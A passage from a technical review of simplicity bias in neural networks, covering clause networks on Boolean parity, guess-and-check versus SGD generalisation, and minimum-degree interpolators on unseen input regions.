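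Without weight decay, the networks learned parities of up to four bits as the training set grew, but their accuracy on parities of six and seven bits never rose above chance. The number of non-zero weights stayed high and was almost the same for every parity, so even networks that had learned a simple function used many of them to represent it.

Weight decay improved accuracy on the missing rows for parities of up to four bits, but made little difference to the longest parities. With 64 training rows, the networks learned "copy one bit" perfectly. The clearest example of the improvement is 4-parity, whose shortest formula has eight clauses of four literals. In the run that Mingard illustrates, the network reached 89% accuracy on the missing rows without weight decay and 100% with it. The weights of the network trained with weight decay corresponded exactly to those eight clauses. Weight decay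 also helped considerably on the other two families of targets, especially with small training sets.

To see how close the networks came to the shortest formula, Mingard compared them with an oracle, a program that searches exhaustively for the shortest DNF formula compatible with the training rows. It treats the missing rows as "don't-care" rows, as a circuit designer would. For parities of up to four bits, the networks with weight decay were almost as accurate as the oracle. This agreement, together with the eight clauses in the 4-parity network, is good evidence that training found the shortest formula or one very close to it.

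A greedy search gave similar results. At each step it tried every possible change to a single weight, measured the accuracy on a batch of training rows, and made one of the changes that scored highest. When several changes tied, it chose the one that left the fewest non-zero weights with probability p, and otherwise picked at random. Setting p to 0.3 had much the same effect as weight decay, with large gains on targets with short formulas and little change on the others. Like SGD, this search always moves toward lower error on a small batch, and unlike Metropolis-Hastings, it isn't guaranteed to sample from a posterior. The results therefore don't seem to depend on the details of the random search.

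### Why more rows make 7-parity worse

For 7-parity, accuracy on the missing rows fell as the training set grew. The shortest completion explains why, and the effect is easiest to see when only one row is missing.

The full formula for 7-parity has 448 literals. If the missing row should be 1, a learner can drop that row's clause and answer 0, which removes seven literals. If the missing row should be 0, its seven neighbours (the rows one bit away) all have output 1. Answering 1 in the missing row lets each neighbour's clause merge with it and lose one literal, which also removes seven. In both cases the wrong completion has 441 literals, so a learner that always picks the shortest formula will get the missing row wrong.

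With more rows missing, the same thing happens less consistently. Every neighbour of a row has the opposite parity, so a learner that gives a missing row the same output as its neighbours gets it wrong. On average, a missing row has 0.9 of its seven neighbours in a training set of 16 rows, and 5.3 in a training set of 96. Each additional neighbour is further evidence for the wrong answer, at least for a learner that prefers short formulas.

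Mingard gives a four-bit example in which the output column for parity is 0110 1001 1001 0110. If the training set is the first four rows, the shortest formula is the parity of the last two bits, which repeats 0110 and is right on four of the other 12 rows. If the training set is the first eight rows, the shortest formula is the parity of the last three bits. This repeats 01101001 and is wrong on all eight remaining rows. (In the seven-bit experiments the training rows were random, so the decline was less extreme.)

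The training rows contain enough information to identify parity if the learner has a suitable bias. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tests TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained on many artificial data tables. Given 127 of the 1,024 rows of ten-bit parity, TabPFN-v2 predicted the others with over 99% accuracy.

### From clauses to ordinary networks

Mingard also trained ordinary ReLU networks of the same shape on the same targets, with continuous weights and real SGD. The results were similar, except that the ordinary networks learned parities of many bits more easily. Mingard attributes this to their slightly weaker bias towards simple functions. The steady decline on 7-parity may therefore reflect the clause network more than neural networks in general.

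Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) studied gradient descent with continuous weights in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, using formulas in which each variable appears at most once. In their experiments, gradient methods found compact networks whose hidden units corresponded to the formula's terms, although many other networks fitted the training data. They prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can't converge to solutions that merely memorise the training examples. The optimal solutions to the related problem of minimising weight size are exactly the networks whose units correspond to the terms. This supports the link between small weights and short formulas without restricting weights to three values, but only for a narrow class of targets. That class excludes parity of two or more bits, because each variable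 appears in every term.

The clause network is also impractical for larger problems, because it would need more than 10^14 hidden units to express every function of 50 bits. The scaling formulas describe large n, but the sampling and training experiments use at most seven bits.

Another limitation is that DNF length predicts what this network learns partly because Mingard and his co-authors built the network out of DNF clauses. The weights fix the constant in each hidden unit so that the unit computes an AND, whereas in ordinary networks the constant is free to vary. The number of literals in a DNF formula would predict poorly what the gate networks learn when they use XOR gates to learn parity.

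## Architecture or gradient descent: which produces the bias

In the clause network, the search method seemed to matter little. Researchers disagree about whether the same holds for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent.

On one account, simple functions take up most of the region of weight space that fits the training rows, so almost any search that ends there will usually find a simple function, and gradient descent is just a fast way to search. On the other account, gradient descent finds simple functions more often than it would if it chose at random from that region. If the first account is right, guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training rows, should generalise about as well as gradient descent. If the second is right, it should do worse.

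Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the first account the volume hypothesis. It is usually stated in terms of accuracy, as the claim that most weights that fit the training data also give good predictions on new inputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the total volume matters, so each well-generalising region can be small if there are enough of them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, add that "generalising well" depends on the target as well as on the network. In the same weight space, most completions can be good when the target is "copy x1" and bad when it is parity. They therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as a separate principle.

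### How many examples guess and check needs

Let p be the probability that a single random draw of the weights computes the target exactly, which is the target's prior P(f). Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that guess and check returns a network with error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is larger than

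(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

The result assumes that the examples are independent random draws, that p is below 1/2, and that δ is below 1/5. The error ε is measured over all inputs, including those in the training set.

The proof starts from the fact that the target always fits the training data. Guess and check therefore stops no later than when it draws the target, which takes 1/p draws on average. Since the draws don't depend on the training data, we can write down a list of about 1/p networks before seeing any examples. A network with an error of ε or more fits N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. If (1/p) × (1 − ε)^N is small, probably no such network on the list fits all the examples, so the first one that fits has an error below ε. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/p. The δ term allows for a longer list than average.

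Suppose p = 2^−20, and we want an error below 10% with 90% confidence. Then ln(1/p) is 13.9 and 3 ln(2/δ) is 9.0, so 229 examples are enough. The search takes at most about a million draws on average. A network with 10% error fits 229 examples with probability about 3 × 10^−11, so even among a million such networks, the chance that any fits is about 1 in 29,000. Halving p increases the number of examples needed by only seven.

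This guarantee is of little use for a seven-bit table, because 229 random draws would miss only about 21 of the 128 rows. A 20-bit table has more than a million rows, of which 229 examples are a tiny part. If all functions of 20 bits were equally likely, p would be 2^−1,048,576, and the formula would require about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of rows.

Buzaglo and colleagues also explain why p can be fairly large in a big network. Take a network with 20 inputs, 100 hidden units and no constants like b, in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose two hidden units are enough to compute the target. A random network computes it if two particular units have the right 40 incoming weights and all 100 output weights are right, with zeros for the 98 spare units. The other 1,960 weights can have any values, because the units they feed into are switched off. So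 p is at least 3^−140, and the formula gives about 1,600 examples. If all 2,100 weights had to be right, it would give about 23,000. (In the clause network, random draws couldn't switch spare units off.)

The number of examples needed therefore depends mainly on the size of the smallest network that computes the target, and only weakly on the size of the network being trained. But with p = 3^−140, the only guarantee on running time is that guess and check takes at most about 10^67 draws on average.

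Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves a similar result directly for Boolean functions. The algorithm draws random trees of AND and OR gates, whose inputs are variables or their negations, until one fits the sample. For a function of n bits, each extra gate that the target needs lowers the guaranteed probability of drawing it by a factor of 8n. With 20 bits that factor is 160, so ruling out trees with less than 90% accuracy takes roughly 48 more examples per extra gate. This figure is rough because the theorem holds in the limit of many variables. Picking random trees instead of random functions is therefore enough to do better than the unbiased learner.

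Berchenko concludes that simplicity bias and good generalisation don't depend on the optimiser. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that a learner can generalise without gradient descent if the target is simple enough. It doesn't establish whether SGD picks the same functions as guess and check, or better ones.

### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by estimating two probabilities for the same function f. One is the posterior P(f|S), the probability that guess and check would return f. The other is the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights and stops as soon as the network fits the training set.

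In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. They trained the network a million times and drew a million samples from an approximate posterior.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. Each function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although both were vastly greater than the average probability of 10^−30. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% of the Bayesian posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. The researchers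 found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

This is strong evidence that the two methods agree closely in these cases, but it rests on several assumptions. Guess and check is infeasible with 10,000 examples, so the researchers replaced it with a Gaussian process, which gives the exact posterior only for infinitely wide networks. For one of the two loss functions, they needed a second approximation. When they checked it against direct sampling on small Boolean data sets, the second approximation tended to underestimate the posterior probabilities, especially for complex targets. All the tasks had two classes, the test sets had at most 100 items, and most comparisons used a single training set.

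The agreement also depended on the data, becoming much closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It largely disappeared when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions found by both methods then accounted for 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the probability for trained networks, and the trained networks had an error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the sizes of the functions' regions in weight space. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, gradient descent will probably end there from most starting points, but the details of the search matter more when the regions differ less in size.

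Training settings affected the error even with correct labels. With Adam, a variant of SGD, the error was 1.13% with 32 examples per step and 2.67% with 512. Mingard and colleagues therefore accept that the optimiser affects the last few percentage points, but they think the prior explains why networks do far better than chance.

Berchenko argues that in very wide networks, gradient descent and guess-and-check both produce a Gaussian process that passes through the training data. But the two processes can differ. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the process that describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their samples missed functions that held 22.5% of the Bayesian probability and about a third of the probability for ordinary SGD.

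Valle Pérez and colleagues had already made a similar Boolean comparison, using their seven-bit network and a target with an LZ complexity of 84. Plain SGD didn't reach zero training error on this task, so they used Adam and a modified SGD that more often selects examples the network has recently got wrong. The probabilities were close to those of the Gaussian process, with some scatter. However, they trained on 118 of the 128 rows, which leaves only 1,024 completions. The agreement also depended on the assumed spread of the random weights, and was much worse with a spread of 1 than with 10. The result gives some support to the first account, but it is little evidence about training sets that leave most of the table open.

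Mingard qualifies the claim in his thesis. He finds that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails with feature learning, when training substantially changes what the hidden units respond to.

### Where gradient descent does better

Guess and check is feasible on real networks when the training set is very small, so no Gaussian process is needed. Chiang and colleagues used guess and check to argue that the architecture explains most of generalisation. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and reached a different conclusion.

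They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten zeros from sevens using 16 examples. They used both guess and check and SGD, and collected 2,000 networks from each method, all of which fitted the 16 examples. Guess and check averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. SGD averaged 83.6% when its starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, so the two methods seem equivalent in that setting. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

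Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. But the scale matters for SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every example correctly, its loss is tiny and the gradients almost vanish. Training effectively stops while some examples are still close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the examples. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found to fit the data, it improved almost all of them.

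In the earlier experiments, Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training at the first perfect fit, whereas Peleg and Hein always trained for 60 passes through the data. The stopping rule can't be the only reason for the disagreement, because Mingard and colleagues also trained some networks for 64 passes beyond a perfect fit, and the results still correlated well with the posterior.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, with up to 32 examples for the digits and 24 for colour photographs:

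| Change | Guess and check | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| more units per layer | accuracy about the same | accuracy improves |
| more layers | accuracy falls | accuracy falls or stays the same |

They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, because width hardly helps random networks. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, because depth hurts both random networks and those trained with SGD. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

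This is all consistent with the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues. With ε and δ both at 10%, their formula requires at least 97 examples even when p is just below 1/2, so it gives no guarantee for 16. Most random networks that fit 16 examples can therefore be mediocre even if most that fit a few hundred are good.

### The order in which networks learn functions

Another reason to credit gradient descent is that it seems to reach simple functions before complex ones. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) make this claim in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. If training reaches simple functions first and stops at the first one that fits, it will tend to stop at a simple completion.

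Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, observed this order on Boolean functions of three bits, in both people and networks. They asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The eight bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two options for each. In every task, a rule based on one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Majority has this property, because "copy x1" agrees with it on six of the eight rows. Participants saw all eight bees in each of 48 rounds and learned after each answer whether it was right.

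People learned the bees that fit the simple rules faster than the exceptions. So did a network with 20 hidden ReLU units, which the researchers trained 1,000 times with Adam from small starting weights. They inferred each person's current rule from their answers and read the network's rule from its outputs. The rule's average sensitivity rose during learning for both people and the network.

The network trained on all eight rows, so there was no choice between completions to observe. The experiment with people did include a test in which each bee had one feature hidden. Among the 20 participants selected for this analysis, those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied on it more in the test. That suggests early rules can affect later guesses, at least in people.

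The order of learning also fits both accounts. If simple functions fill large regions of weight space, a search with no bias towards them is still likely to find them early. Mingard and colleagues compare this with evolution, where common structures often appear first because more mutations lead to them. The order would be evidence for a bias in gradient descent only if it favoured simple functions by more than their volume predicts, and Rubruck and colleagues didn't measure volume.

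### How the advantage changes with more data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noticed that the conflicting results came from training sets of very different sizes. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used much larger sets and, according to Pakman and colleagues, estimated volumes with techniques from molecular dynamics. For many models, most of the volume with low training error had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, this disappeared once the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study of a small network that separates points on a spiral, also found that most of the volume with zero training error had very high test accuracy.

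Pakman and colleagues studied intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Guess and check would take far too long at these sizes, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for measuring volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude. Each weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of networks. The base model has 75,958 weights.

The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It starts by assuming that all the counts are equal, then repeats these steps:

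1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1.

At first the search often visits common combinations of accuracies, which raises their estimates and makes further visits less likely. Eventually it visits all combinations about equally often, and by then the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm then reduces the factor and continues the search to refine the estimates. The longest run took 645 hours.

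Among networks that fit all the training images, the counts fall off rapidly on both sides of a peak, so a random fitting network almost certainly has a test accuracy near the peak. The researchers compared this accuracy with that of binary networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set at each step. These are the results for the base model on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Both tasks have ten classes, and the last column divides the error of random networks by that of trained ones:

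| Data | Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

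Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap was smaller with 600 training images than with 30 for every architecture and both data sets, though it didn't always shrink steadily. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6.

The ratio of errors falls on Fashion-MNIST, so random networks really are catching up there, but it rises on MNIST for the base model and for the deeper and wider networks. Part of the narrowing on MNIST therefore comes from both methods approaching 100%, which leaves less room for a gap. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points in every case. These experiments make the reconciliation plausible, but they don't reach the point where the two methods match. For evidence that they do, Pakman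 and colleagues rely on Yang and colleagues, who used different networks and a different method.

The amount of data is probably not the only factor. Pakman and colleagues found that wider random networks generalised slightly better in nearly every case, while Peleg and Hein found almost no effect of width. Depth helped random networks on the spiral data, hurt them in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and had mixed effects in the binary networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails in this model when the network is wide compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

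### Truth tables with few known rows

If Boolean functions follow the same pattern, the prior alone will poorly predict how a network completes the truth table when it has seen only a few rows. Many completions still have a substantial share of the weight space at that point, and the choice among them may depend on the scale of the starting weights and on how long training continues after the first perfect fit. As more rows rule out alternatives, SGD and guess and check should agree more often. This is an inference, because the experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues used only images.

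The Boolean evidence so far suggests a smaller role for gradient descent. In the seven-bit tanh experiments, random weights predicted the complexity of the completions fairly well, even with only 32 known rows. But training stopped at the first perfect fit, so those experiments could easily have missed an effect like the one Peleg and Hein found.

It is also unclear what counts as "few" rows. Thirty-two rows are a quarter of a seven-bit table, while 600 images are a negligible fraction of all possible images. The bound for guess and check suggests comparing the number of examples with ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights compute the target function. By that measure, 32 rows would be plenty for "always 0" and far too few for a function that random weights almost never compute.

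Small truth tables would allow a direct test. With five input bits and 16 training rows, a learner with no bias fits the data about once in 65,536 draws, and a network biased towards simple functions should fit a simple target more often. Guess and check therefore takes little compute at this size. Its outputs on the 16 unseen rows could be compared with those of SGD row by row, without using a Gaussian process or binary weights.

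## What networks infer when a whole region of inputs is missing

In most of the experiments so far, the missing rows were a random sample of the truth table. When a whole region is missing, only the network's inductive bias determines its answers there. Abbe and colleagues call getting those answers right "generalisation on the unseen".

### XOR completed as OR

Take the target x1x2, with +1 for false and −1 for true. The product is −1 when exactly one of the two bits is true, so the target is XOR. The input (−1, −1) never occurs in training. In every other row at least one of the bits is +1, so

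(1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0

Multiplying this out gives x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1. The two sides agree on every training row, but the left has degree 2 and the right has degree 1:

| x1 | x2 | x1x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (missing) | +1 | −3 |

A network that learns the lower-degree polynomial outputs −3 in the missing row, where the target is +1. The output is a real number, so we take its sign to get a Boolean answer. The sign of −3 is −1, which means true, so the network has completed XOR as OR.

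Every function of x1 and x2 that fits the three training rows has the form

(1 − α)(x1 + x2 − 1) + αx1x2

where α, the leakage, measures how much of the higher-degree solution the network has learned. In the missing row this equals −3 + 4α, so the answer is XOR only if α is above 3/4. At α = 1/2 the output is exactly −1 and the function is OR itself. As a function with outputs of ±1, OR therefore has degree 2, just like XOR. The degree-1 alternative is available only because the network can output other numbers.

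This example can't show that degree is the right measure of simplicity, because OR also has a shorter DNF formula, lower average sensitivity and lower entropy than XOR.

### The minimum-degree interpolator

An interpolator is a function that fits all the training rows exactly. Abbe and colleagues compare interpolators by their degree profiles. A degree profile lists the sum of a function's squared coefficients on products of each length, from longest to shortest. Three-bit majority, for example, has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ.

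The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the lowest profile. It is unique because if two different interpolators shared the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile.

The profile distinguishes functions of the same degree. If the target is x1x2 + x1x3x4 and x1 is always +1 in training, then x1x2 + x3x4 and x2 + x3x4 both fit and both have degree 2. The second is the minimum-degree interpolator, because it replaces x1x2 with the single variable x2.

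In the earlier example of three voters, the first two never both vote against (−1). The minimum-degree interpolator is then

½(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)

When the first two voters both vote against, this equals 2x3 − 1, which is +1 if the third votes for and −3 if the third votes against. The third voter therefore decides alone, even when outvoted two to one. Unlike the true rule, this completion does not treat all three voters alike.

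### Why random features favour low degree

Abbe and colleagues prove that a random-feature model with enough hidden units learns a function that approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as the total number of input bits, n, grows. The model has one hidden layer with fixed random weights. Gradient descent on the squared error adjusts only the weights from the hidden units to the output, which start at zero. The result holds when the target depends on a fixed number of bits, the same bits define the missing region, and the hidden units' nonlinear function gives enough weight to every product of up to that many variables.

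The proof expands each hidden unit as a sum of products of input variables. The random weights have a typical size of 1/√n, so the squared coefficient of a product of k variables averages about n^−k. To give that product a coefficient c in the final function, the output weights need a total squared size of about c²n^k. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it approximately minimises

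Σ (coefficient)² × n^(number of variables in the product)

Each extra variable in a product multiplies the squared norm of the weights needed to represent it by n, so with many input bits the model uses a longer product only if no combination of shorter ones fits. In this model, the preference arises because the random hidden layer makes long products require larger weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weight norm.

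In the XOR example, the objective is (1 − α)²(1 + 2n) + α²n², which is lowest at α = (2n + 1)/(n + 1)². This gives leakage of about 12% for 15 input bits and 5% for 40. These figures ignore constants that depend on the hidden units, but Abbe and colleagues measured less leakage with 40 bits than with 15.

ReLU units don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because they give too little weight to products of three or any larger odd number of variables. A random-feature model with ReLU units can therefore fail to favour a product of three variables over one of four. The researchers tested this by training models on x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6 with x1 always +1. A model with polynomial units learned x2x3 + x4x5x6, consistent with the theorem. The ReLU model also replaced x1x2x3 with x2x3, but it gave x4x5x6 and x1x4x5x6 equal coefficients.

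The proofs for networks that train every layer cover only linear networks, whose hidden units output their weighted sums unchanged. These networks can learn only a constant plus a weighted sum of single variables. If one bit is always +1 in training, that bit and a constant fit the data equally well, and the minimum-degree solution uses the constant. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps finds this solution as the starting weights shrink towards zero. One proof covers diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of two or more weights. The other covers two-layer fully connected networks and requires a condition on the relative sizes of the starting weights.

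Linear networks behave this way because they learn some parameters faster than others. The constant added at the output changes quickly from the first step, while any path through several tiny weights changes slowly. By the time the other weights have grown, the constant already supplies the frozen bit's contribution to the output. This explanation is still a conjecture for deeper fully connected networks, though an experiment with four layers supports it.

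### Transformers and leaky solutions

Transformers are outside the scope of these proofs, so Abbe and colleagues tested them by experiment. They used 15 input bits, trained on every input outside the missing region, and averaged over ten runs. The table shows the three targets, two of which can output numbers other than ±1:

| Target | Missing inputs | Minimum-degree replacement |
|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | x1 = x2 = −1 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
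| x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x3x1 | x1x2x3 = −1 | x3 − 1.25x1 + 1.5x2 |
| sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits, arranged in a circle | x1 = x2 = x3 = −1 | x1x2x3 becomes x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x1 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1 |

The transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolator in all three cases. The circular target is the most informative, because it has a short description that treats every position alike. The minimum-degree interpolator breaks that symmetry by replacing one product out of 15, and the transformer did the same. On the missing inputs, the replacement gives 7 instead of −1, a squared error of 64. These inputs make up one eighth of all inputs, so the average squared error is 8, and the transformer's measured error was 8.14. When the researchers added a penalty for outputs that change when the input bits are shuffled, the error fell to 0.95.

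Two other networks learned leaky solutions, which mix the minimum-degree interpolator with some of the higher-degree target. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, with four hidden layers. The other was a mean-field network, which averages the outputs of very many hidden units and has a first layer that changes substantially in training. Going from 15 to 40 input bits didn't reduce the leakage in either. Larger learning rates (the size of each gradient step) increased the MLP's leakage on x1x2, but the leakage always stayed below 1/2. It would have to exceed 3/4 for the MLP's output to match XOR, so even the MLP's leakiest solutions still matched OR.

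The bias can also weaken when the input has few bits beyond those the function depends on. A transformer trained on the parity of four bits, with one bit frozen at +1, almost recovered the true function when the input had no other bits. When the input also included a few irrelevant bits, it learned the parity of the three unfrozen bits instead.

The transformer's bias towards low degree also depends on design choices unrelated to the target, including the type of attention. Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different input positions. In the main experiments, every position could use every other, and the network had a learned marker for each position. The researchers also tried causal attention, where each position can use only itself and earlier ones, and removed the markers. With 16 bits, the target x1x2 and x1 frozen at +1, the leakage rose to 0.55.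 When they froze x2 instead, it was about zero. With x1 frozen, restoring the markers lowered the leakage from 0.55 to 0.17.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, exploit this dependence. A standard transformer learned all the seen rows of the XOR task but got the missing row wrong in each of five runs. They then added an attention mask, a set of adjustable numbers that strengthens attention between some positions relative to others. When the mask started with a pattern linking the two relevant bits, the transformer got the missing row right in every run. The mask also raised accuracy on the missing rows of three-voter majority from 60% to 100%. On XOR, masks of the same size with random or uniform starting values had no such effect. Building the same pattern into the transformer's ordinary attention weights also had no such effect, and the pattern faded during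 training.

These results show that a transformer can extrapolate XOR, but the designer has to supply information that the training rows lack. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the designer knows in advance how the inputs interact.

### A frozen bit and its influence

If one bit is +1 in every training row, half the truth table is missing. The minimum-degree interpolator replaces that bit with +1 in every product, so its output doesn't depend on the bit. In each missing row, it gives the target's output for the same row with that bit flipped to +1. It is therefore wrong exactly where flipping the bit changes the target's output, which happens in a fraction of the missing rows equal to the bit's influence.

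For seven-bit majority, each bit has an influence of 20/64, so the interpolator gets 20 of the 64 missing rows wrong. For "copy x1" with x1 frozen, the influence is 1, so the interpolator gets every missing row wrong, as in Lattimore and Hutter's example of a learner that sees only the first half of the table.

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues proved a version that also covers real-valued target functions. In this version, half the mean squared error over all inputs equals the influence. They tested it on a function of 11 bits. The first three bits select a position among the other eight, and the output is the majority of the three bits starting there, or of fewer bits near the end of the string. They froze each of the eight bits in turn and trained each network 40 times.

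For an MLP and a transformer, the error was close to the influence of the frozen bit. Shorter products also gained their coefficients earlier in training than longer ones. The MLP-Mixer combines positions through fully connected layers instead of attention. Its errors followed the same trend but were higher than the influence. It had a weaker preference for short products, and learned the constant 1 and the frozen bit to about the same extent.

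A learner that output 0 in every missing row, halfway between the two possible answers, would have an error of 1/4 on this scale for any target with outputs of ±1. The minimum-degree interpolator, which ignores the frozen bit, does worse whenever the bit's influence is above 1/4. A researcher who knows the target can predict the error from this influence, but the training rows alone aren't enough to calculate the influence, because the frozen bit never changes in them.

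### Longer inputs

Networks often fail on problems longer than those they trained on. Abbe and colleagues study a version in which the number of bits stays the same but training inputs contain at most r true bits (−1s). The target is the parity of k bits, where k is larger than r. Among any r + 1 bits, at least one is +1, so the product of (x − 1) over those bits is zero on every training input. Any product of more than r variables can therefore be replaced with a combination of products of at most r variables, as in the XOR example, where k = 2 and r = 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree r or less fits all the training rows.

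For r = 2, and with s standing for the number of true bits among the k, that polynomial is

1 − 2s + 2s(s − 1)

For r = 2, the polynomial equals 1, −1 and 1 at s = 0, 1 and 2, matching parity. At s = 3 and 4 it equals 7 and 17, while parity is −1 and 1. In general, the polynomial has degree r in s and changes sign r times between s = 0 and s = r, so it can't change sign again. For every s above r, it gives the same Boolean answer as at s = r, which is right for only every second value of s.

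The raw outputs are even less accurate. Abbe and colleagues prove that the mean squared error exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r". For 15-bit parity and r = 6, this lower bound is about 9 million.

They also trained an MLP on 15-bit parity, limiting inputs to at most 6 to 10 true bits in some runs and setting no limit in another. With lower limits, the network gave less weight to the full product and more to shorter products. The theory predicts this direction, but the MLP's bias is leaky and the theorem describes only the exact minimum-degree interpolator.

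Networks can fail in a different way when longer problems use positions that carried no information in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) models this by fixing the extra bits at +1 during training. It proves a no-free-lunch theorem that no learner can succeed on every target in this setting. It also shows that different architectures trained by gradient descent can find minimum-degree interpolators built from different sets of basic functions, which need not be products of input variables. The same target can therefore be low-degree for one architecture and high-degree for another.

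In their simplified model of attention, the crucial choice is how the network represents positions. Absolute position encodings limit what the model can carry over to new positions. Relative encodings, which depend on the distance between two positions, let it apply the same rule at new positions if the target also depends on relative distance. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a task that isolates the selection of a position. With a relative encoding, the rule carries over exactly to longer inputs, while absolute encodings tie it to the training range.

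A few long examples can also help. Chen and colleagues explain that such examples rule out interpolators that ignore the later positions, so their theorem, which assumes there are no long examples, doesn't apply.

### Adding inputs by degree

The same bias can help a network learn parity when no region is missing. Abbe and colleagues sort a random training set by the number of true bits in each input. Their algorithm, Degree-Curriculum, works as follows:

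1. Train on the inputs with at most r true bits until the error falls below a threshold.
2. Raise r, add the inputs that now qualify, and continue training from the current weights.
3. Repeat until the training set is complete.

At each stage, a network with the low-degree bias learns a polynomial of degree at most r. For a parity target, the products in that polynomial contain only relevant bits, and the network uses them to build the longer products of the next stage. It can therefore identify the relevant bits gradually instead of finding one very long product in a single step.

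An MLP learned 16-bit parity from fewer examples with this curriculum than with ordinary training. It also learned 30-bit parity with the curriculum, but failed without it even with 100,000 examples. Both methods used the same training sets and settings, so the order of the examples accounts for the difference.

If the training set is random, the method has to start from few examples. Only about 16 of 100,000 random 30-bit inputs have five or fewer true bits. Abbe and colleagues expect the curriculum to work more efficiently if the learner can request the inputs it needs.

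### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the rule often fails when inputs can take more than two values. They trained a transformer on the product x1x2 with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, where at least one of x1 and x2 was always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x1 + x2 − 1. Instead, the transformer learned a function very close to

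½(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²)

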